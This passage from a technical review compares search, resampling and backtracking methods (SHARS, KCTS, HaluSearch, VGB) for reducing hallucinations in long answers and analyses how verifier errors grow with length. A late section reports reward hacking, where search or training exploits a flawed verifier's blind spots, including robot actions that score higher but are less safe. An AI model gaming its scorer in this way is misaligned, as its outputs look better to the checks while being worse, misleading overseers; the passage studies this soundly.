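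Shorter answers explain little of the rest. The total number of claims fell from 18.5 to 15.9 and 14.2, a much smaller change than the fivefold range of lengths that Zhao and colleagues tested. Deleting false claims from finished answers also could not produce the whole result, because the number of supported claims rose.

Li and colleagues present SHARS as a way to stop snowballing, since the model no longer builds on its own false statements. The results do not show that SHARS works for this reason, because filtering out false claims and letting the model continue would raise precision even if errors never led to further errors.

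One result from SHARS suggests that false sentences in the context are not the main danger. After rejecting a sentence, SHARS temporarily leaves it in the context while the model writes the next one, so that the model does not repeat the same content. With rewriting switched on, this gave a precision of 69.4%, compared with 64.8% for an alternative that relied on random sampling for variety. The comparison is not clean, because the version that kept rejected sentences also answered fewer prompts (91.8% compared with 95.6%).

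When the program could not rewrite mixed sentences, it had to discard every sentence that contained even one doubtful claim, and the share of prompts it answered fell from 91.8% to 54.4%.

The choice of detector mattered less than one might expect, since precision was still 70.1% with a simpler score based on token-level entropy. This seems to conflict with the finding that entropy cannot separate true from false claims in long answers. The two results may be compatible if SHARS measured entropy on short answers to its questions rather than on the long text. Sampling new sentences and rewriting old ones might also help even when the detector is poor.

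SHARS needs about 10 to 50 times the computation of greedy decoding. According to Paper Notes, it matches the precision of Self-Endorse with one third to one half of the computation. Of these studies' results, this is the closest to a comparison at equal computation on long factual prose, and it favours checking sentence by sentence over checking agreement among whole drafts. The reported results do not include best-of-N with the same detector.

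Training a model to be more factual and checking its sentences can work together. In one test, a model trained with FactAlign had a precision of 53.1%, and adding SHARS raised it to 80.6%. A gain this large was possible only because almost half the claims were false to begin with, and models with low error rates have much less room to improve.

*STARS* applies similar resampling to short segments with a fixed number of tokens and reports that this is much more efficient than best-of-N. But its score measures how well a text fits human preferences, and a fluent false statement can score well, so the result is weak evidence that the method improves factual accuracy.

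### Reasoning before answering

A model can also use extra computation to reason, which requires no search program or separate judge. In the HaluSearch tests, adding a prompt to think step by step raised accuracy by an average of only 2.7 points for Llama and 2.1 for Qwen, much less than best-of-20 did. Neither model had the reinforcement learning that produces today's reasoning models, so the test provides little evidence about those newer models. In the running-sum experiments by Sinha and colleagues, the Qwen3 models were unaffected by their earlier errors only when thinking was switched on.

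Reasoning can itself introduce false statements. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) points out that a reasoning model normally bases its final answer on everything in its reasoning, including claims it was unsure about. A biography might then state as fact a date the model had only guessed while reasoning. The paper proposes separating exploration from commitment by having the model estimate the reliability of each reasoning step and use only reliable content in the answer. Like SHARS, this method filters claims before later text can rely on them, but it does so before the answer begins.

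None of the three tree-search studies compared its system with a model trained to reason. They therefore do not show whether tree search or longer reasoning improves long factual answers more when both use the same amount of computation.

### Longer outputs

The studies of KCTS, HaluSearch and Monitoring Decoding did not measure how each method's benefit changes with output length. The KCTS study used a single length limit for each task, and the other two tested their methods mostly on short questions. Li and colleagues tested SHARS on long-form benchmarks, including FActScore with a 200-word limit, but the reported figures do not compare its benefit at different lengths.

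An experiment with KCTS comes closest. Choi and colleagues used the search only for the first few tokens of each 32-token reply and let ordinary sampling write the rest:

| Tokens chosen by search | Agreement with the source |
|---|---|
| None | 75.7 |
| 5 | 85.9 |
| 10 | 86.4 |
| 16 | 90.0 |
| 32 | 91.8 |

The first five tokens account for nearly two thirds of the gain. A good opening evidently leads to a more faithful reply, at least for the next 27 tokens. But in a 500-word report, the first sentence probably has little effect on whether a date on the second page is right. Zhao and colleagues found that even a false first sentence did not affect the accuracy of the rest of a biography.

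The way KCTS labels its training data could also cause trouble in long texts. KCTS gives the label 0 to every token after the first unsupported one, even if the later tokens are accurate. Once an answer contains a mistake that the program cannot undo, a classifier that had learned this rule perfectly would give every continuation the same low score, so the search could not use the scores to choose between them.

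Longer outputs also take more computation, and how much more depends on how a system scores partial answers. KCTS needs 50 rounds per token at any length, so its number of network runs grows in proportion to the output's length. Growth is also roughly proportional for Monitoring Decoding and SHARS, which check each block or sentence once or a few times.

HaluSearch has to complete the answer from every candidate sentence. Even if it searched only once per sentence, with 50 completions each time, a five-sentence answer would require about 500 sentences of completions and a 50-sentence report about 61,000. HaluSearch is also limited to 20 rounds, each of which adds at most one level to the tree, so in a 50-sentence report it could not choose any sentence after the twentieth.

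## How mistakes in judging partial answers grow with length

A guided search extends the partial answers that a verifier rates highly, so the verifier's accuracy limits how good the final answer can be. If a false opening gets a high score, the program writes more continuations of it and discards better openings. Best-of-N needs one judgement per finished answer, but search needs one at every step, so a longer answer gives the verifier more chances to be wrong. Rohatgi and colleagues calculated how these mistakes add up and designed a method that sometimes deletes text. Under certain conditions, their method stops the mistakes from growing with length.

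### A slight preference, repeated at every step

Suppose a model writes strings of the letters a, b and c, all equally likely at every position, and the user wants strings without a c. With an exact value function, which gives the expected final score of a partial answer, the program would pick a and b equally often. If the verifier instead scores every partial answer ending in a at 1 + ε times its true value, the program picks a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε), or 52.4% if ε is 0.1.

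A string of 100 letters will contain about 52 a's on average instead of 50. Chance alone typically moves the count by about five, so the bias is hard to notice. A string of 10,000 letters will contain about 5,238 a's on average instead of 5,000, while chance typically moves the count by only 50. Someone guessing from one string whether the verifier was biased could be right about 59% of the time at 100 letters and 99% of the time at 10,000.

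Rohatgi and colleagues prove that over H steps the output distribution moves away from the correct one by at least the order of

min(ε√H, 1)

on a scale where 0 means that the two distributions are identical and 1 that they do not overlap. All the strings are still free of c's, so the damage in this example is a skew. A verifier with a slight preference for claims about awards would similarly fill a long biography with awards. If the model often got awards wrong, the biography would also become less accurate.

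The bias builds up even though no single score is off by more than 10%. Exact values cancel from one step to the next, but the biased scores leave behind a factor of 1.1 for every *a*. A string of 100 *a*'s becomes 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, times as likely as a string of 100 *b*'s, although the verifier rates it only 1.1 times as highly.

The scores would cancel if they were consistent, meaning that each partial answer's score equalled the probability-weighted average of the scores after each possible next token. A consistent verifier can still be wrong, but its error doesn't grow with length. There is no particular reason to expect verifiers to be consistent when they are trained to predict a score separately for each partial answer.

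The size of the inconsistency from one step to the next is called the Bellman error. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) proves that the computation needed can grow exponentially with length unless this error is small. Its efficient methods assume an error on the order of one divided by the number of steps. The paper also proves that a program that follows a single path without correcting it cannot get arbitrarily close to the right distribution unless the verifier is perfect.

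### A verdict that comes one step late

A verifier's score may also reflect a mistake only after the program has made it. In the second example by Rohatgi and colleagues, the model generates random zeros and ones, and the user prefers ones strongly enough that 73% of the digits should be ones. The verifier gives each partial answer the correct score for that answer without its last digit. These scores are never wrong by more than a factor of two, but they are the same whether the last digit is a zero or a one. The program therefore picks between the two at random, and only half of its digits are ones.

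Factual text could cause the same problem if a verifier can't judge a date until the sentence around it is complete. The verifier's score would then come too late to help choose the date, but the program could still use the score to go back and change it.

### Beam search with exact values

Beam search can go wrong even if every value is exact. In an appendix, Rohatgi and colleagues describe a task in which the model writes H random digits. With H at 20, the scores are:

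| First digit | Last ten digits | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All zeros | 1 |
| 0 | Anything else | 0 |
| 1 | Anything | 1/512 |

An answer that starts with 0 has one chance in 1,024 of ending in ten zeros, so its value stays at 1/1,024 for the first ten digits. An answer that starts with 1 has a value of 1/512. Beam search ranks partial answers by value, so with a width of up to 512, it has discarded every answer that starts with 0 by the time it reaches the tenth digit, and it ends with a score of 1/512. Sampling in proportion to probability times value starts with 0 a third of the time, and then reaches a perfect score because the values are exact.

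Beam search fails here because it ranks partial answers by their average outcome, which favours a safe but poor opening over a risky one that could lead to an excellent answer. It would succeed if it ranked them by the best reachable score instead, but that is harder to estimate from samples. On other tasks, beam search with average values does better than sampling.

### Letting the program delete

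The method that Rohatgi and colleagues propose is called VGB, for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking. It adapts a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989 for sampling solutions to problems such as SAT. The program moves around the tree of partial answers as follows:

1. Start with an empty answer.
2. Give each possible next token a weight equal to its probability under the model times the verifier's score for the text with that token added.
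3. Give the deletion of the last token a weight equal to the verifier's score for the current text.
4. With probability ½, do nothing. Otherwise, draw one of these moves at random, in proportion to the weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, and return the text if it is complete. If it isn't, start again.

Step 3 is the only real change from ordinary step-by-step guidance. It works because the same score affects both how often the program enters a partial answer and how often it leaves. In an example with strings of two letters, an exact check of finished strings, and a verifier that overrates "a" by 10%, the program moves from the empty answer to "a" 52.4% of the time and to "b" 47.6%. But when it moves from "a", it deletes the letter 52.4% of the time, compared with 50% for "b".

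Over a long walk, these extra deletions exactly cancel the extra visits, and "aa", "ab", "ba" and "bb" become equally common. The same holds for answers of any length. A wrong score for a partial answer changes how much time the program spends at that partial answer, but not the proportions in which it returns finished answers. Errors in the scores of finished answers do not cancel, because no later step can correct them.

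### Conditions and cost

The main guarantee requires an exact check of finished answers, and every partial score must be within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. VGB then gets as close as desired to the correct distribution, even if ε stays the same as answers get longer. The number of steps in a run is of the order of

H² × (1 + ε)⁴

apart from logarithmic factors. A run may end on an unfinished text, since its chance of ending on a complete answer is only guaranteed to be at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H). Getting a complete answer can therefore take about H runs, or of the order of H³ steps in total. A variant that stays longer on complete answers reduces the total to about H².

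For an answer of 500 tokens, H² is 250,000 and H³ is 125 million. If each step is a sentence and the answer has 25 of them, H² is 625 and H³ is 15,625, but each step takes more computation because the program has to sample possible sentences instead of listing tokens. Redrawing whole answers can still take far more computation. For 100 letters from the a/b/c model, H³ is one million, but a program that redraws the whole string would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ attempts on average to get one without a c.

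VGB also has to take its steps one after another. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) analyses an alternative that keeps many partial answers at once, copies those with high scores and drops those with low scores. It proves essentially the same guarantee for this method, which needs only H rounds because the language model can process all the partial answers in parallel.

Factual prose rarely has an exact final check. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore prove a weaker result that requires neither this check nor a bound on every score. The ratio of estimated to true values and its inverse only have to be close to one on average over the texts that lead to good answers. VGB then gives most good answers at least a reasonable share of the probability they should have, but it may also return bad ones, and the bound on the number of steps grows as H⁵.

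Even this condition is stricter than it may seem, because training normally makes a verifier accurate on the model's ordinary output. If good answers are rare, such a verifier can still be useless on the texts that lead to them. Suppose only one sequence of 40 binary digits is acceptable. After 20 digits, the chance of completing it is at most one in a million. A verifier that gives zero to every text of up to 20 digits is therefore off by at most a millionth on those texts, but it provides no guidance for the first half of the answer.

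### Tests on brackets, code and missing letters

All the experiments with VGB were small. In the a/b/c task, which used strings of 5 to 10 letters and a trained verifier, VGB came closer to the right distribution than step-by-step guidance did, and its advantage grew as the strings got longer.

Another task was designed to delay the verifier's judgement. Strings of 32 to 50 digits were divided into blocks, and the last digit of each block showed whether the sum of the block's other digits was odd or even. The verifier soon learned to read this last digit but had trouble adding up the others before it appeared. A program that cannot delete has to guess correctly in every block, and with ten blocks the chance of that is 1 in 1,024. After the earliest stages of verifier training, VGB found acceptable strings in less time, and its advantage again grew with length.

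The most detailed results come from a small transformer that had to close round and square brackets in the right order. It received 16 brackets of a kind rare in its training data and had to write 16 more and an end marker. Each method wrote 3,000 answers:

| Method | Steps per answer | Correct | Different correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Step-by-step guidance | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
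| Best of 8 tokens at each step | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Best of 32 tokens at each step | 544 | 92.6% | 1 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Deletion raised accuracy from 58.0% to 93.2% but took 23 times as many steps. Choosing the best of eight tokens would have been a better way to get a single correct answer, with about a third of VGB's computation. VGB's main benefit was variety. Adding momentum, which makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, cut the number of steps by four fifths. However, in a separate test, the version with momentum matched the right distribution no more closely than step-by-step guidance did.

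Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, also generated test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the correct distribution of list lengths more closely than step-by-step guidance did, but the two methods were about the same on the types of item in the lists and the number of different answers. The same model then generated 32-token sentences without the letter "e". GPT-4o mini rated VGB's sentences more coherent than those from a program that only blocked the letter. This task needed no trained verifier, because a program can check for an "e" directly.

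These programs stopped at the first complete answer instead of running for a fixed number of steps, which saves time but loses the exact guarantee. In the two-letter example, strings that start with "a" would make up 51.2% of the output, compared with 52.4% without deletion and 50% in theory. The benefit on Python tests disappeared when the verifier's input was the network's internal state at only the last token, rather than an average over all the tokens written so far.

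None of these experiments involved factual prose, and their longest outputs had 50 digits. The results support the theory that deletion limits the damage from a flawed verifier, but they don't show that deletion reduces hallucinations in a long report.

### How accurate the verifier has to be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how search depends on the accuracy of the verifier. CodeLlama-13B wrote database queries, as well as short Python programs to solve school mathematics problems. The researchers first simulated a verifier that gave the true score with a chosen probability and the opposite score otherwise. When the verifier was right 80% of the time or less, tree search consistently did worse than best-of-N and repeated revision of a draft. At 90%, its results improved sharply and it began to beat both.

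The next experiment used real verifiers. The table shows the percentage of correct queries on two collections of database questions, Spider and BIRD. Greedy decoding scored 62.3% on Spider and 16.0% on BIRD.

| Verifier | Spider: best-of-N | Spider: tree search | BIRD: best-of-N | BIRD: tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 57.5% | 55.5% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| CodeLlama-13B, trained to judge and shown each query's result | 70.3% | 67.5% | 23.7% | 21.7% |
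| Perfect verifier | 71.0% | 76.2% | 27.0% | 29.3% |

Given a correct and a wrong query, the untrained verifier scored the correct one higher 58% of the time on Spider and 49% on BIRD. Training the verifier and giving it the results of running the queries raised these figures to 89% and 85%. That was enough for best-of-N to clearly beat greedy decoding, but not for tree search to beat best-of-N. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower. Chen and colleagues found that when a wrong partial query got a high score, the search continued from it and explored little else.

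A 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, still lists a verifier accuracy of at least 90% as a requirement for Monte Carlo tree search. That figure comes from short programs and randomly placed errors, so it shouldn't be treated as a constant. If an answer requires five correct choices in a row and the search cannot go back, a verifier that is right 90% of the time will get all five right 59% of the time. With 50 choices, it would need about 99% accuracy to do as well.

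Factual verifiers are probably not very accurate. The claim checker of Zhao and colleagues agreed with human annotators on 89% of claims, even though it judged complete claims rather than unfinished text. In their survey, Wei and colleagues also describe noisy scores for knowledge-based tasks as fragile.

More computation doesn't make up for a poor verifier. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with independent sampling, using two 7-billion-parameter models. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of the finished answers was correct. The table shows by how many percentage points beam search with a value function led independent sampling on competition problems. In the last row, neither the models nor the verifiers had been trained on problems of that difficulty.

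| Problems | 1 finished answer | 32 finished answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest level | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Hardest level | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Hardest level, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 |

The search also had an advantage: it generated eight candidates for every path it kept, so it wrote far more text for the same number of finished answers. Between 77% and 89% of its failures happened because the verifier discarded every partial answer that could still have led to a correct solution. The verifier made this mistake most often when few good partial answers were available, which is when a search should be most useful.

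Choosing candidates at random, but giving higher-scoring ones a better chance, raised the rate of keeping a good path by up to 11.8 percentage points. This fits the theoretical argument for sampling from a verifier's scores instead of always taking the highest one. However, Yu and colleagues' measure favours independent sampling, because a user would still have to find the correct answer among the 32.

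More checking can help with mistakes in judging answers. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote many complete answers and checked them repeatedly. The largest gains came from increasing both the number of answers and the amount of checking.

### Searching for a verifier's blind spots

A search favors answers with high scores, including those the verifier scored high by mistake. Suppose one in every 1,000 answers is false but gets a higher score than any true answer. Best-of-10 would return such an answer about 1% of the time, and best-of-1,000 about 63% of the time. This may have happened on a small scale in the bracket experiment, where accuracy fell from 97.5% to 92.6% when the program chose the best of 32 tokens at each step instead of the best of eight.

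*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that control robots. In one group of tasks about human safety, the robot completed the task safely 82% of the time when a verifier chose among 30 actions, but only 70% when it chose among 75. In another task, the verifier's score for the chosen actions rose as the number of actions grew, while their true score fell. These examples were picked to show the effect. Over all 60 cases with a flawed verifier, going from one action to 75 still raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, about half the improvement that a perfect verifier gave.

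Training a model against a flawed verifier creates a similar problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with a verifier that agreed with a stronger panel 76 to 82% of the time reached its best result partway through training. A model trained with a verifier that agreed 92% of the time kept improving until the end. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) suggests that scores that are too high do more harm than scores that are too low, although the difference was uncertain in its repeat runs. Overrating would also do more harm in a search, because the search discards an underrated answer but builds on an overrated one.

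A verifier that is too strict also causes problems. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), a program proposes up to five next steps and has to choose one even if the verifier rejects all of them. On mathematics problems, the verifier rejected every proposal at 10 to 26% of steps, depending on how heavily the program weighted the verifier's scores. Deleting an earlier step would be an alternative to choosing a rejected one.

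### Detectors that weaken after the first false claim

A hallucination detector used as a verifier may miss more false claims once an answer has started to go wrong. In Chakrabarti's tests, semantic entropy averaged 0.255 for the first false claim in an answer from Qwen3-8B and 0.167 for false claims that directly followed another. A program that rejected claims with entropy above 0.2 would catch a typical first false claim but accept a typical follow-on. If it missed the first one, it would tend to miss the next ones too.

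A search could make this worse by preferring such text. Suppose it ranks partial answers by average semantic entropy, and one answer already contains a false claim. Each later claim that builds on it then lowers the average, so a consistent false story can rank above an answer with a single isolated error. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens in practice.

Random errors, like those in the simulation by Chen and colleagues, would partly average out over a long answer, but errors that all favour the same false story would not. They could also break a condition of VGB's main guarantee, which assumes an error factor that stays the same at any length. If a program multiplies the scores of individual claims, and the verifier overrates each follow-on claim by 10%, the combined score for a text with 50 of them is too high by a factor of about 117.

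In the bracket task, the verifier's scores dropped soon after a mistake and stayed low, so the program had many chances to go back. Semantic entropy, by contrast, is highest at the first false claim and lower afterwards, so the best time to delete the error is immediately. This favours checking each sentence before writing the next, as SHARS does. It also favours verifiers that compare each claim with an outside source, because earlier errors in the text don't change the evidence for a claim such as a birth year.
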